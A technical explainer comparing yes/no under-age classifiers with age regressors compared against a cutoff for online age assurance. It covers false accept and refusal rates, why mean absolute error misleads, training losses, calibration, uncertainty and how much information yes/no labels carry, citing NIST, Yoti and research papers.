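# Deciding whether someone is under a legal age: direct classifiers and thresholded age estimates

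## The under-age decision and two ways to build it

Age assurance means establishing whether a person is old enough, or young enough, for something that a law or a company's rules restrict by age. The traditional method is to check an identity document. Many online services instead infer age from material that is easier to collect. The most common input is a photograph of the face. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the field, also lists voice and gestures, and some large platforms use the way people use their accounts. The services make the inference with a machine-learning model, a program that developers fit to examples of people whose ages they know or believe they know.

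A chat service that must keep sexual role play and graphic violence away from users under 18 has to decide which users are under 18. A new user enters a date of birth, which may be false, and the service's only other evidence may be a few weeks of account activity or one selfie. Its developers can train a direct classifier on examples labelled "under 18" and "18 or over", so that it predicts one of those two labels. Alternatively, they can train an age regressor on examples labelled with ages, so that it estimates the user's age, and then compare the estimate with a cutoff such as 18.

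The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-analysis software from companies around the world, draws the same distinction. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) call the yes/no design "age verification" and the numeric design "age estimation". They point out that an age estimate can always be converted into a yes/no answer by comparing it with the legal age. The reverse is impossible, because an answer of "under 18" doesn't show whether the model would have estimated 9 or 17. Outside NIST, "verification" often means a check of documents, and "estimation" often covers both designs.

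### A deployed system of each kind

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18. It uses how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. Users can check in the settings whether they have been classified as under 18 or as 18 and older, and accounts in the younger category get extra restrictions. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

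All of this fits a direct classifier, but it only describes the output. Neither OpenAI document describes the model's internals, and a system that estimated an age and then disclosed only whether it was under 18 would look the same to a user. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes both companies' models as "age inference", the trade press's term for systems that work from behaviour. The term describes the input and doesn't specify which of the two designs a system uses.

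Yoti, a British company, sells software that estimates a person's age as a number from a photograph of their face. A service can compare that estimate with whatever cutoff it needs. Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) reports that the software put 99.3% of 13-to-17-year-olds under 21 and 99.0% of 6-to-12-year-olds under 13. These are the vendor's own figures, published days before 25 July 2025, when new duties under the UK's Online Safety Act began requiring platforms to use "highly effective" age checks. Facial age estimation counts as one, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*.

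Some research systems fall between these two designs. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (Bovo, Loukas and Davis, 2026) is aimed at virtual-reality headsets, whose outward-facing cameras can photograph the wearer's hands but not the face. Its models estimate an age and a spread, then use both to calculate the probability that the person is at least 18. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-head model, a single network in which one output gives an age and four others give yes/no answers for different legal ages. An earlier paper, *Are you eligible?* (2018), proposed a direct classifier for adulthood for use at polling stations, bars and tobacco machines.

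### The two errors and their names

Either design can fail in two ways. A *false accept* is an under-age person whom the system treats as old enough. A *false refusal* is a person who is old enough but whom the system treats as under age or sends to a further check. Write *a* for a person's actual age, *L* for the legal age, *â* for the estimated age and *c* for the cutoff. For an age regressor that accepts everyone with *â* ≥ *c*:

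false accept rate = P(*â* ≥ *c* | *a* < *L*)

false refusal rate = P(*â* < *c* | *a* ≥ *L*)

The false accept rate is a share of the people who are under the legal age, and the false refusal rate is a share of those who are not. A direct classifier has the same two rates. It returns a score *s* for being under age and accepts when *s* is below a cutoff *t*, so "*s* < *t*" replaces "*â* ≥ *c*" and "*s* ≥ *t*" replaces "*â* < *c*". Services often set the age cutoff *c* several years above *L*, as a "challenge age".

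Papers differ in what they mean by "positive". Hanaoka and colleagues count a person as positive when the system passes them as old enough, so their false positive is a minor who gets through. Bovo and colleagues do the same. In forensic work and child-protection screening, the software is used to find children, so "positive" means that it has detected one. *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning* (2019) uses "false positive" for an adult whom the software classes as under age. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), it means an image without a child that the detector flags as containing one. Yoti also counts under-age results as positive. Its "true positive rate" of 99.3% is the share of 13-to-17-year-olds correctly placed under 21, which leaves a false accept rate of 0.7% at that cutoff. Comparing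 Yoti's true positive rate with one that follows NIST's convention would mean comparing the share of minors stopped with the share of adults admitted.

A second trap is that error rates can leave out people about whom the system declines to decide. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, designed an age regressor called SwinAge for enrolment in Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. With a plain cutoff of 18, the false accept rate on their test photographs was 5.67% and the false refusal rate 2.35%. They then tried a band of 2.9 years on either side of 18, inside which the system passes the case to a document check. The rates fell to 1% and 0.38%, but these count only errors made outside the band. The 0.38% is not directly comparable with the 2.35%, because it leaves out adults whose estimates fall inside the band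 and who must produce documents, which is a false refusal in the sense defined above.

How much each error matters depends on what the system does with the result. In ChatGPT, a false accept gives a minor the adult version, while a false refusal leaves an adult with the restricted version until they prove their age. Athar and colleagues propose a scheme in which a mismatch between estimated and declared age only prompts a human operator to look at the record.

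### Why mean absolute error cannot settle the choice

Developers of age regressors usually advertise their mean absolute error, or MAE. For *N* test images it is the average distance in years between estimated and actual age:

MAE = (1/*N*) × Σ |*â* − *a*|

The vertical bars discard the sign, so an estimate that is too high counts the same as one that is too low. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an article on NIST's more recent results, gives the example of a 17-year-old estimated as 14 or as 20. Both are three-year errors, but a system with a cutoff of 18 would reject the minor at 14 and accept them at 20. A regressor that returned 14 for every 17-year-old would have the same MAE on that group as one that always returned 20, but the first would have a false accept rate of 0% and the second 100%.

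In a less artificial case from NIST's measurements, Hanaoka and colleagues ran six companies' algorithms on photographs of males aged 14 to 17, taken in US immigration offices, and counted how many each algorithm placed at 25 or over. Unissey's algorithm had a lower MAE on this group than ROC's (3.4 years against 4.2), but it placed 10.7% of the boys at 25 or over, against 4.1% for ROC's. A service that used 25 as its cutoff and chose Unissey's algorithm for its lower MAE would have made more than twice as many false accepts as with ROC's.

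Keeping the sign of the error helps somewhat, because the mean error, the average of *â* − *a*, shows whether a regressor tends to overestimate or underestimate. Biometric Update reports that algorithms broadly tend to overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people. Near a legal age of 18, this bias produces false accepts. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. A regressor that returned 14 for half of all 17-year-olds and 20 for the rest would have a mean error of zero for that group and still accept half of them.

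An MAE also depends on the ages of the people tested. Athar and colleagues report 2.94 years for their whole test set, which runs from infants to people in their seventies, but 2.07 years at the threshold of 18 and 3.76 at the threshold of 60. The overall figure therefore overstates the error at 18 and understates it at 60. Even a low MAE allows mistakes near the threshold. According to a 2026 government study quoted by POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, an average error of one or two years still allows a 16-year-old to pass for 18.

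MAE cannot rank a direct classifier against a regressor, because the classifier returns no age. Both designs have a false accept rate and a false refusal rate, so they can be compared on those. Research on detecting minors has moved towards such measures, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) notes that this work evaluates error rates at 16 or 18 rather than MAE alone.

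### Legal age and apparent age

Some of the error near the legal age occurs with either design. A legal age refers to chronological age, the time since a person's date of birth. A model working from a photograph can judge only apparent age, which can differ from chronological age. Athar and colleagues list genetics, lifestyle and sun exposure among the reasons people of the same age look different.

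Hanaoka and colleagues illustrate the gap with the artist Noah Kalina, who has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000. They ran the six algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures, from his twenties to his early forties. All six overestimated his age, typically by around five years and often for the entire period. The estimates also varied from day to day, with a standard deviation above two years even in the best case. In a one-minute video of a 58-year-old researcher, the estimates moved by a few years from frame to frame while he changed expression and took off his glasses, according to NIST's summary of the study.

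A service could plausibly reduce the jumps by taking several photographs and averaging the age estimates. Averaging would not fix the persistent gap, where the software always takes someone to be five years older than he is. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why this happened with Kalina. He was an adult throughout, but a 15-year-old with the same gap would repeatedly pass a cutoff of 18.

Changing the design would not remove this kind of error either. Suppose that 100 people give a model exactly the same visual cues, and that 40 of them are 17 and 60 are 18. However the model is built, it gives all 100 the same answer, so the system makes either 40 false accepts or 60 false refusals. If *p* is the share of under-age people among those with a given set of cues, any system that uses only those cues will be wrong about at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The same limit applies to account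 signals, since some 17-year-olds and some 19-year-olds use a chat service in much the same way. Only further information lowers the limit, such as a document or an earlier photograph taken at a known age, which NIST plans to test.

The training labels can be wrong as well. SwinAge's labels are the dates of birth declared on Aadhaar records, the same dates the system is meant to audit. Its MAE therefore measures distance from declared age, as Athar and colleagues acknowledge.

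### What the choice turns on

If neither design can avoid this overlap, the overlap is not a reason to prefer either one. Up to 2024, NIST had found no sign that a dedicated classifier outperforms an estimate with a cutoff, but its evidence was thin.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the people a calibrated model scores as 10% likely to be under 18, about 10% are. A direct classifier gives such a score, though it may not be calibrated. Turning an age estimate of 19.2 into a probability requires measuring how often people with that estimate are minors. That frequency depends on the base rate, meaning the share of under-age people, or of each single age, in the population that the service checks. Base rates also affect measured error. Hanaoka and colleagues found that ROC's algorithm put 2.0% of 14-year-olds at 25 or over, but 10.3%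 of 17-year-olds, so its measured error rate would be about five times lower in a test on 14-year-olds than in one on 17-year-olds.

The designs may also differ in the data they need near the boundary. A direct classifier for age 18 is trained with the same label for a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old, whereas a regressor is trained on their ages, which show that the 17-year-old is close to 18. Experiments are needed to establish whether that extra detail improves decisions at 18, or whether training the regressor mainly improves distinctions that don't matter here, such as 40 versus 45.

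An age estimate can also be reused. A company may face legal ages of 13, 16 and 18 in different countries or for different features, and it can compare the same estimate with several cutoffs. A cutoff is the value of the estimate or the score at which the decision changes. A yes/no model classifies people only against the single age used in its training labels.

Finally, a regulator or outside auditor may have to check the system. With numeric estimates and verified birth dates, an auditor can see how much too high or too low each estimate was and work out what a different cutoff would have done. From a log of yes/no answers, the auditor can tell only which ones were wrong, unless the operator also provides the scores behind them.

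## How each model turns an image into a decision

A model returns the same output for people of different ages if their images contain the same visual cues. That output depends on the loss, the formula that scores each output against the known answer during training. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over its examples.

### What each loss estimates

Suppose ten people in the training data look identical to an age regressor and are 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 28 years old. The regressor must give all ten the same estimate *â*. Under squared error, (*â* − *a*)², the average loss is lowest at their mean age, 19. Under absolute error, |*â* − *a*|, it is lowest at their median age, 17. Raising the estimate slightly increases the absolute error for each person at or below it and reduces the error for each person above it by the same amount. The average therefore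 stops falling once at least half the people are at or below the estimate.

Gneiting (2009) sets out both results in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, which covers predictions reported as a single number. The mean and the median are equal when the distribution of ages is symmetric. They usually differ when it is skewed (*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, 2023). In the example, the 24-year-old and the 28-year-old raise the mean to 19, even though six of the ten people are minors.

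A direct classifier usually has a loss called binary cross-entropy. If *s* is its score for being under 18, the loss is −log *s* for a minor and −log(1 − *s*) for an adult. When a share *p* of the people with certain cues are minors, the average loss for those cues is

−*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)

Its slope is −*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero only at *s* = *p*. The best score for the ten people is therefore 0.6, the share of them who are under 18. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) calls losses "proper" if they suit estimating a probability as well as a yes/no label. Cross-entropy is a standard example, and *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) states the same result for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy written in terms of the network's raw output.

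| Training loss | What it estimates | Output for the ten people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean age | 19 | Accept, at an age cutoff of 18 |
| Absolute error | Median age | 17 | Refuse, at an age cutoff of 18 |
| Yes/no cross-entropy | Probability of being under 18 | 0.6 | Refuse, at a probability cutoff of 0.5 |

A real network only approximates these values, because its data and capacity are limited. Developers also change the target when they weight examples unequally. Minors are scarce in public face datasets, so a developer might count each minor's loss *w* times. The best score is then *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With *w* = 3, people who have a 10% chance of being under 18 receive a score of 0.25. The weighting doesn't change how people rank by score, but the score is not a probability unless someone calibrates it.

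The loss used in training should also match the measure used in testing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while another reported 0.05 every day. The second had the lower mean absolute error (MAE), 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours medians and the prices were heavily skewed. Ages are unlikely to be that skewed, but a developer who trains regressors on squared error and then ranks them by MAE could still reject the one that estimates the mean best.

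### Why the decision needs only one probability

Let *F* be the cost of a false accept and *R* the cost of a false refusal. For a person whose cues give a probability *p* of being under age, accepting costs *pF* on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Accepting is the cheaper choice when *pF* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

*p* < *R*/(*R* + *F*)

The image affects the decision only through the probability that the person is under 18. If a service considers a false accept nine times as bad as a false refusal, it should accept people for whom that probability is below 0.10, whether their average age is 21 or 25.

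Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) use the same penalties to score probability forecasts in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. For a cutoff *θ*, the penalty is *θ* for a false alarm and 1 − *θ* for a missed event. At *θ* = 0.10, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the nine-to-one ratio above.

If a service prefers to cap false accepts rather than weigh the two kinds of error against each other, it still needs only *p*. Admitting people in order of increasing *p* until it reaches the cap lets in as many adults as possible with the available cues.

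The argument assumes that all false accepts are equally bad. A service that considers it worse to admit a 9-year-old than a 17-year-old also needs to know how probable each age below 18 is.

### When the two designs agree

An age regressor can make the best decisions without ever calculating *p*, provided that its estimate puts people in the same order as *p* does. Assume that the ages of people with a given set of cues follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and spread *σ* (the standard deviation). The probability of being under 18 is then

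*p* = Φ((18 − *m*)/*σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If *σ* is the same for every image, *p* falls steadily as *m* rises. With a spread of three years, a mean of 18 gives a probability of 0.50, a mean of 20 gives 0.25, a mean of 22 gives 0.09 and a mean of 25 gives 0.01.

Every age cutoff *c* then has a matching probability cutoff, *t* = Φ((18 − *c*)/*σ*). In this example, a challenge age of 25 accepts the same people as a probability cutoff of about 0.01. A direct classifier that had learned the true probabilities would have no advantage over a regressor that had learned the true means.

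This result holds for a bell curve or any other distribution that keeps the same shape and spread as it shifts along the age scale. The spread can also grow with estimated age, which would fit the larger errors that Athar and colleagues found at 60 than at 18. As long as (*m* − 18)/*σ* keeps rising with *m*, a higher estimate still means a lower probability of being under 18. The equivalence fails when two people with the same estimate have different probabilities of being under 18.

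The exception is a cutoff at the legal age, where the agreement between the two methods does not depend on the spread. A regressor trained on absolute error estimates the median age of people with a given set of cues. If that median is 18 or more, at most half of those people are under 18, so comparing the median with 18 is the same as comparing the probability of being under 18 with 0.5, however much the spread varies from image to image. But few services that protect minors would accept someone with a 45% chance of being under age. They raise the cutoff above the legal age, and the agreement then depends on the spread.

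### Two faces that the designs rank differently

Suppose face A is in a sharp photograph and face B is in a blurred one. People who look like face A have a mean age of 21 with a spread of two years, and people who look like face B have a mean age of 22 with a spread of five years. If both age distributions are normal, the direct classifier and the age estimator rank the two faces in opposite orders.

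| | Face A | Face B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 21 | 22 |
| Spread | 2 years | 5 years |
| Probability of being under 18 | 0.067 | 0.21 |
| Age cutoff of 21.5 | Refuse | Accept |
| Probability cutoff of 0.10 | Accept | Refuse |

Suppose 1,000 people who resemble A and 1,000 who resemble B apply. The age cutoff admits everyone who resembles B, including about 212 minors, and turns away everyone who resembles A, including about 933 adults. The probability cutoff does the reverse, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds, admitting about 67 minors and turning away about 788 adults. No age cutoff would accept only A, because a cutoff of 21 or lower accepts both faces, one above 22 refuses both, and anything in between accepts only B.

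A fixed safety margin has the same weakness. Athar and colleagues' band of 2.9 years around 18 ends at 20.9 for everyone. When a person's estimated age is 20.9, the probability that they are under 18 is about 7% if the estimate has a spread of two years, and 28% if the spread is five years.

How often this happens depends on how much the spread varies between real images, and there is some evidence that it does vary. Gaul and colleagues report an MAE of 4.07 years on their main test set, but 4.66 on the blurriest fifth of their images and 4.70 on the fifth with the lowest contrast. These groups also differ in people's ages and in source collections, so image quality may not explain the whole difference.

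In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) built a network that predicts the mean and standard deviation of human guesses of a person's age from a photograph. They used 7,591 photographs, each with about 38 guesses. The predicted standard deviation was typically about 4.2 years, but it was low for a young adult shown as an example and high for a child and for elderly people. They argue that a single number is not enough when age estimates are used for age restrictions.

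The spread of the raters' guesses measures how much they disagree, but the decision at 18 depends on the spread of actual ages. Thirty-eight people can agree that a 16-year-old looks 20. A service that put the raters' spread into the formula for *p* would calculate the chance that a rater guesses under 18, which could be far from the chance that the person is under 18.

### Predicting a distribution instead of one age

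A regressor could handle faces A and B correctly if it instead estimated the 10% quantile, the age below which 10% of people with those cues fall. This is the best output under a loss that penalizes each year of overestimation by 0.9 and each year of underestimation by 0.1. The quantile is 18.4 for face A and 15.6 for face B, so a cutoff of 18 accepts A and refuses B. Ehm and colleagues prove in general that comparing a quantile with a threshold earns the same score as comparing the corresponding probability with a cost ratio. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) likewise notes that a quantile is the best single forecast for simple decisions about whether to pay for protection.

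Training a quantile regressor fixes the relative weights of the two types of error, so a service that later wanted to accept only people with less than a 5% chance of being under 18 would have to retrain it for the 5% quantile.

An age-distribution model avoids this by estimating the probability of each age. In one version, the network has one output for each year of age, and a function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Gaul and colleagues' network has 102 outputs, for ages 0 to 101. Its loss is again cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's true age. For any set of cues, the loss is lowest when the probability of each age equals that age's share of the people with those cues. For the ten people in the earlier example, the best probabilities are 0.1 at age 15, 0.2 at 16, 0.3 at 17 and 0.1 at each of the four older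 ages. The probabilities below 18 add up to 0.6, the same value a direct classifier is trained to output.

The other common version assumes a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian, and outputs only its mean and spread. Bovo and colleagues trained their hand-image models this way, with the loss

½ (log *σ*² + (*a* − *m*)²/*σ*²)

The first term penalises a wide spread, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the spread. A model receives a large penalty if it predicts a small spread and is wrong by ten years, and a small one on every image if it always predicts a large spread. The average loss is lowest when *m* and *σ* match the true mean and standard deviation. Bovo and colleagues then calculate the probability of being at least 18 as 1 − Φ((18 − *m*)/*σ*) and admit anyone for whom it reaches a chosen level.

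In effect, this gives each image its own challenge age. At one of their settings, which requires a 92.3% probability of adulthood, the mean must be at least 18 + 1.43*σ*. An image with a spread (*σ*) of four years needs an estimate of at least 23.7, and one with a spread of ten years needs at least 32.3. Bovo and colleagues put the average spread of their best model at about 7.2 years, which corresponds to a challenge age of about 28. They inferred that spread from the model's MAE by assuming its errors follow a well-calibrated normal distribution.

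### Thresholding the mean or the mass below 18

A service that uses an age-distribution model can compare the mean of the distribution with an age cutoff, or it can add up the probability of all ages below 18, known as the mass below 18, and compare that with a probability cutoff. If it uses the mean, it ignores the spread and treats faces A and B just as a plain regressor would. A system described as using a "distribution" may therefore still ignore uncertainty.

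Gaul and colleagues' network outputs a softmax distribution over ages, but for their age-only baseline they used only its mean and varied the age cutoff. To keep false accepts at 1% of minors, they had to raise the cutoff from 18 to 32. They attribute the bias towards false accepts at the cutoff of 18 to the large majority of adults in the training data. Some of the increase may also come from images for which the predicted distribution is wide, because a single cutoff high enough for these unclear faces also applies to the clear ones.

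Gaul and colleagues found that an added output trained directly on "under 18" did better than thresholding the mean of the predicted age distribution. They did not report how well thresholding the total probability the distribution gave to ages below 18 would have done. Without that result, the added output could have done better because training on yes/no labels produced a better network, or only because a probability is a better basis for the decision than a mean. Their comparison is therefore evidence against thresholding the mean, but little evidence about thresholding the probability below 18.

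### When the assumed shape is wrong

The accuracy of the estimated probability that someone is under 18 depends on the age distribution used to calculate it. For the ten people aged 15 to 28, the best Gaussian matches their mean age of 19 and standard deviation of 3.95 years exactly. It gives a probability of 0.40 for ages below 18, although six of the ten are minors. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, the Gaussian model would accept all ten, while a well-trained direct classifier would refuse them all.

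The Gaussian assumption matters more for strict cutoffs, because they depend on the far end of the distribution. With a mean of 25 and a spread of three years, a Gaussian puts about 1% of people under 18. But if 4% of the people with these cues were 17-year-olds who look unusually mature, and the rest clustered around 25, the mean and spread could be the same with four times as many minors. For people who resemble face A, the Gaussian puts 6.7% under 18. The mean and spread alone guarantee only that the share is no more than 31%, by a standard bound in probability theory called Cantelli's inequality.

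Bovo and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption behind their challenge ages still needs validation between 15 and 21. Each of their test groups had only about seven people aged 16 or 17, too few to reveal an error of a few percentage points in that range.

A softmax over single ages needs no such curve, but some training methods impose one. Paplhám and Franc (2023) compared several of these methods in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*. One method, DLDL, replaces each true age with a small bell curve around it, which widens the predicted distribution. If the bell curve had a spread of two years, face A's predicted spread would grow from 2 to 2.8 years and its probability of being under 18 would rise from 0.067 to 0.14, so the service would refuse it at a cutoff of 0.10. Another method, the Mean-Variance loss, penalises wide distributions. If this halved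 face B's spread, its probability of being under 18 would fall from 0.21 to 0.055 and the service would accept it.

Neither distortion necessarily affects the MAE, which Paplhám and Franc used to compare the methods. Once they had pre-trained the networks on a large image collection, no specialised method did significantly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Because ordinary cross-entropy trains a network to predict the true share of each age, it is the safer choice for a service that intends to use the total probability assigned to ages below 18.

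The spread can also be wrong when the images differ from those the model was trained on. Foitos and colleagues tested their networks on a second collection of photographs. For two of their methods, the MAE rose from about 8 years to 16, yet the predicted uncertainty increased only slightly. For a third, called Flipout, the MAE tripled while the predicted uncertainty fell. They interpret the stable values from the first two methods as a sign that the uncertainty estimates carry over to new data. But for a decision at 18, a spread that barely changes while the errors double is a problem, because it puts the calculated probability too close to 0 or 1.

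A direct classifier can also be overconfident on unfamiliar images, but it still has the advantage of estimating the probability of being under 18 without relying on a mean, a spread or an assumed curve. If the ages of people with the same visual cues are skewed or fall into two clusters, its target is still the true share of minors among them. A softmax over ages trained with ordinary cross-entropy has the same target when its outputs below 18 are added together, but it must also learn the share of people at each age.

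## Training data and accuracy near the legal age

A direct classifier and an age-distribution model can both be trained to estimate the probability that someone is under 18, but they may need different numbers of photographs to learn it, because the classifier's yes/no labels don't record how far each person's age is from 18.

### How much information a yes/no label carries

Assume again that the ages of people with a given set of cues follow a bell curve with mean *m* and spread *σ*, and that the developer knows *σ* but not *m*. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate an unknown such as *m*. It adds up across observations, and with enough of them, the average squared error of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total information.

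An exact age carries information of 1/*σ*². A yes/no label carries

φ(*z*)² / [*σ*² Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))], with *z* = (18 − *m*)/*σ*

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. The numerator reflects how quickly the share of minors changes when *m* changes, and Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*)) is the variance of a yes/no outcome. As a fraction of the information in an exact age, the label therefore carries φ(*z*)²/[Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))]. The fraction is largest when the mean is exactly 18, where it equals 2/π, or about 64%.

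| Mean age, if the spread is 3 years | Distance from 18 | Information relative to an exact age | Yes/no labels that match 100 exact ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 15 or 21 | 1 spread | 44% | 228 |
| 12 or 24 | 2 spreads | 13% | 763 |
| 9 or 27 | 3 spreads | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

When a group's mean age is 27, almost everyone in it is an adult, so one more "adult" label hardly helps to distinguish a mean of 26 from a mean of 28. For the same reason, once a direct classifier for a legal age of 18 has learned to recognise small children, more photographs of 5-year-olds add almost nothing to its training.

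Statisticians call replacing a number with a yes/no value dichotomisation, and they have warned about this loss for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting one of two correlated variables at its mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases, and that splitting it away from the mean loses more. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), a paper on mapping disease, also finds the largest losses where prevalence is close to 0% or 100%. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues describe a large literature that firmly favours keeping the original numbers.

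*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study of 21,435 clinical trials, 66% of which had a yes/no outcome. Those trials had larger standard errors than the others, even though they had more participants on average. One reader of the post commented that a yes/no decision doesn't require yes/no data, giving the example of a track coach who times runners with an ordinary stopwatch before selecting or rejecting each one.

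### What the calculation assumes

An exact age is more informative than a yes/no label only if the developer assumes that ages follow some curve, such as the bell curve. Suppose a developer adds several 26-year-olds to a group with a mean age of 20. The estimate of *m* rises, and the calculated probability of being under 18 falls for everyone with those cues, because the whole curve shifts toward older ages. Without assuming a curve, a developer can only count how many people in the group are under 18, for which a yes/no label is as good as an exact age. For the ten people aged 15 to 28 in the earlier example, the curve gave a probability of 0.40 and the count gave 0.60.

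An age-distribution model with a separate output for each year doesn't assume that ages follow a particular curve. So for any one set of cues, it has no more information than a direct classifier for estimating the share under 18. Exact ages may still help indirectly, because a network trained to distinguish 15 from 17 and 17 from 20 may learn features that are also useful at 18.

The calculation also assumes that every face has the same known spread. A commenter on Erik's post gives a counterexample of two groups with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a cutoff half a unit below the mean, 31% of the narrower group and 40% of the wider group fall under it. A study with 443 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in yes/no outcomes, but comparing the groups' means would not reveal it. Exact ages contain the difference in spread but, as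 with faces A and B, a regressor that outputs only a mean does not use it.

### When the regressor's advantage runs out

A rough calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a regressor has a lasting error of *b* years for a certain kind of face, and that this error differs between kinds of faces, so that no change of cutoff removes it. With *n* photographs of people at the boundary, its squared error is about *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. A direct classifier flexible enough to have no lasting error would have a squared error of about 1.57*σ*²/*n* if one converted its probability back into a mean age. The two are equal at

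*n* = 0.57*σ*²/*b*²

If the spread is three years and the regressor has a lasting error of half a year, the classifier overtakes it after about 21 photographs of that kind of face. If the lasting error is only 0.1 years, it takes about 510. This calculation favours the classifier by assuming it has no lasting error, which real classifiers do have, but it shows why the regressor's advantage should be greatest in small datasets.

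Researchers have proved more general results of this kind for business decisions. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) study decisions such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. A firm can fit a statistical model of demand and then work out the best order, or it can choose the model parameters that would have led to the lowest costs on past data. Fitting the model first leads to better decisions when the model can represent the true pattern of demand and the firm has enough data, but choosing parameters by cost does better when the model cannot represent that pattern.

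*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives an example with a single cutoff. An outcome equals a feature *x* plus random noise, the best decision changes at *x* = 0, and the learner knows everything except where that change occurs. If the learner uses regression, the extra loss from its decisions halves each time the data double. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 examples, a method that searched directly for the cutoff with the lowest loss improved more slowly, with the extra loss falling by about 37% per doubling. All cutoffs between two neighbouring values of *x* have the same loss on the training data, so the direct search cannot choose among them. Regression can, because it uses the sizes of the outcomes. Hu and colleagues also found that direct training helps simple models that cannot match the true relationship exactly.

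These results don't transfer exactly to age checks, because a direct classifier trained with cross-entropy also estimates first and decides afterwards. It estimates the probability that someone is under the legal age, and the service then compares that probability with a cutoff. Training doesn't search for the cutoff with the lowest expected loss. But the classifier estimates less than an age regressor does, so it relies on fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

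*Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) compares logistic regression and similar classifiers with methods that learn a single score and divide it into ordered classes, much as a service divides estimated ages at 18. With a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data, the classifiers reach the lowest possible error for any data distribution. The single-score methods can retain additional error, depending on the distribution, that more photographs would not remove.

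Another theoretical paper, *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020), studies models with more parameters than training examples. In its setting, the conditions that make regression error small also make classification error small, but the reverse doesn't hold. A model can therefore put people on the correct side of a boundary while its numeric estimates are poor. This is a further reason not to infer accuracy at 18 from MAE, but it doesn't favour either kind of label.

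### Estimates pulled towards the middle

Regressors fall short of the ideal model most visibly when they overestimate young people's ages. Athar and colleagues measured this error for SwinAge on the Aadhaar photographs and six public collections. On average, the network overestimated the ages of people under 20 in all seven and underestimated the ages of people 60 and over. The error changed direction at around 30 to 40. The average overestimate for people under 20 was 0.3 years on the Aadhaar photographs and 0.8 on MORPH2, a collection of police mugshots, but 4.8 on AgeDB and 5.8 on CACD2000, which both contain photographs of celebrities.

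A perfectly trained regressor would still show some of this pull. It should estimate 17 for a 15-year-old who looks like people with a mean age of 17, so its estimates vary less than actual ages do. On the Aadhaar photographs, the variance of SwinAge's estimates was 97.3% of the variance of the recorded ages. If its errors are roughly normal, its MAE of 2.94 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. For ages spread evenly from 0 to 75, a regressor that had errors of that size and returned the correct mean age for every set of cues would have a ratio of about 97.1%. The reduced variance on the Aadhaar photographs is therefore not evidence of bad training.

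The mix of ages in the training data can add to the pull, and this also affects direct classifiers. If a collection contains few minors, they are also a small share of the people with any given set of cues, so the classifier learns to give low under-18 scores. Gaul and colleagues found that their under-18 output, like their age estimate, let too many minors through at its default cutoff. A service can correct a uniform pull by moving the cutoff, but no single cutoff can correct a pull of 0.8 years on one kind of photograph and 5.8 years on another.

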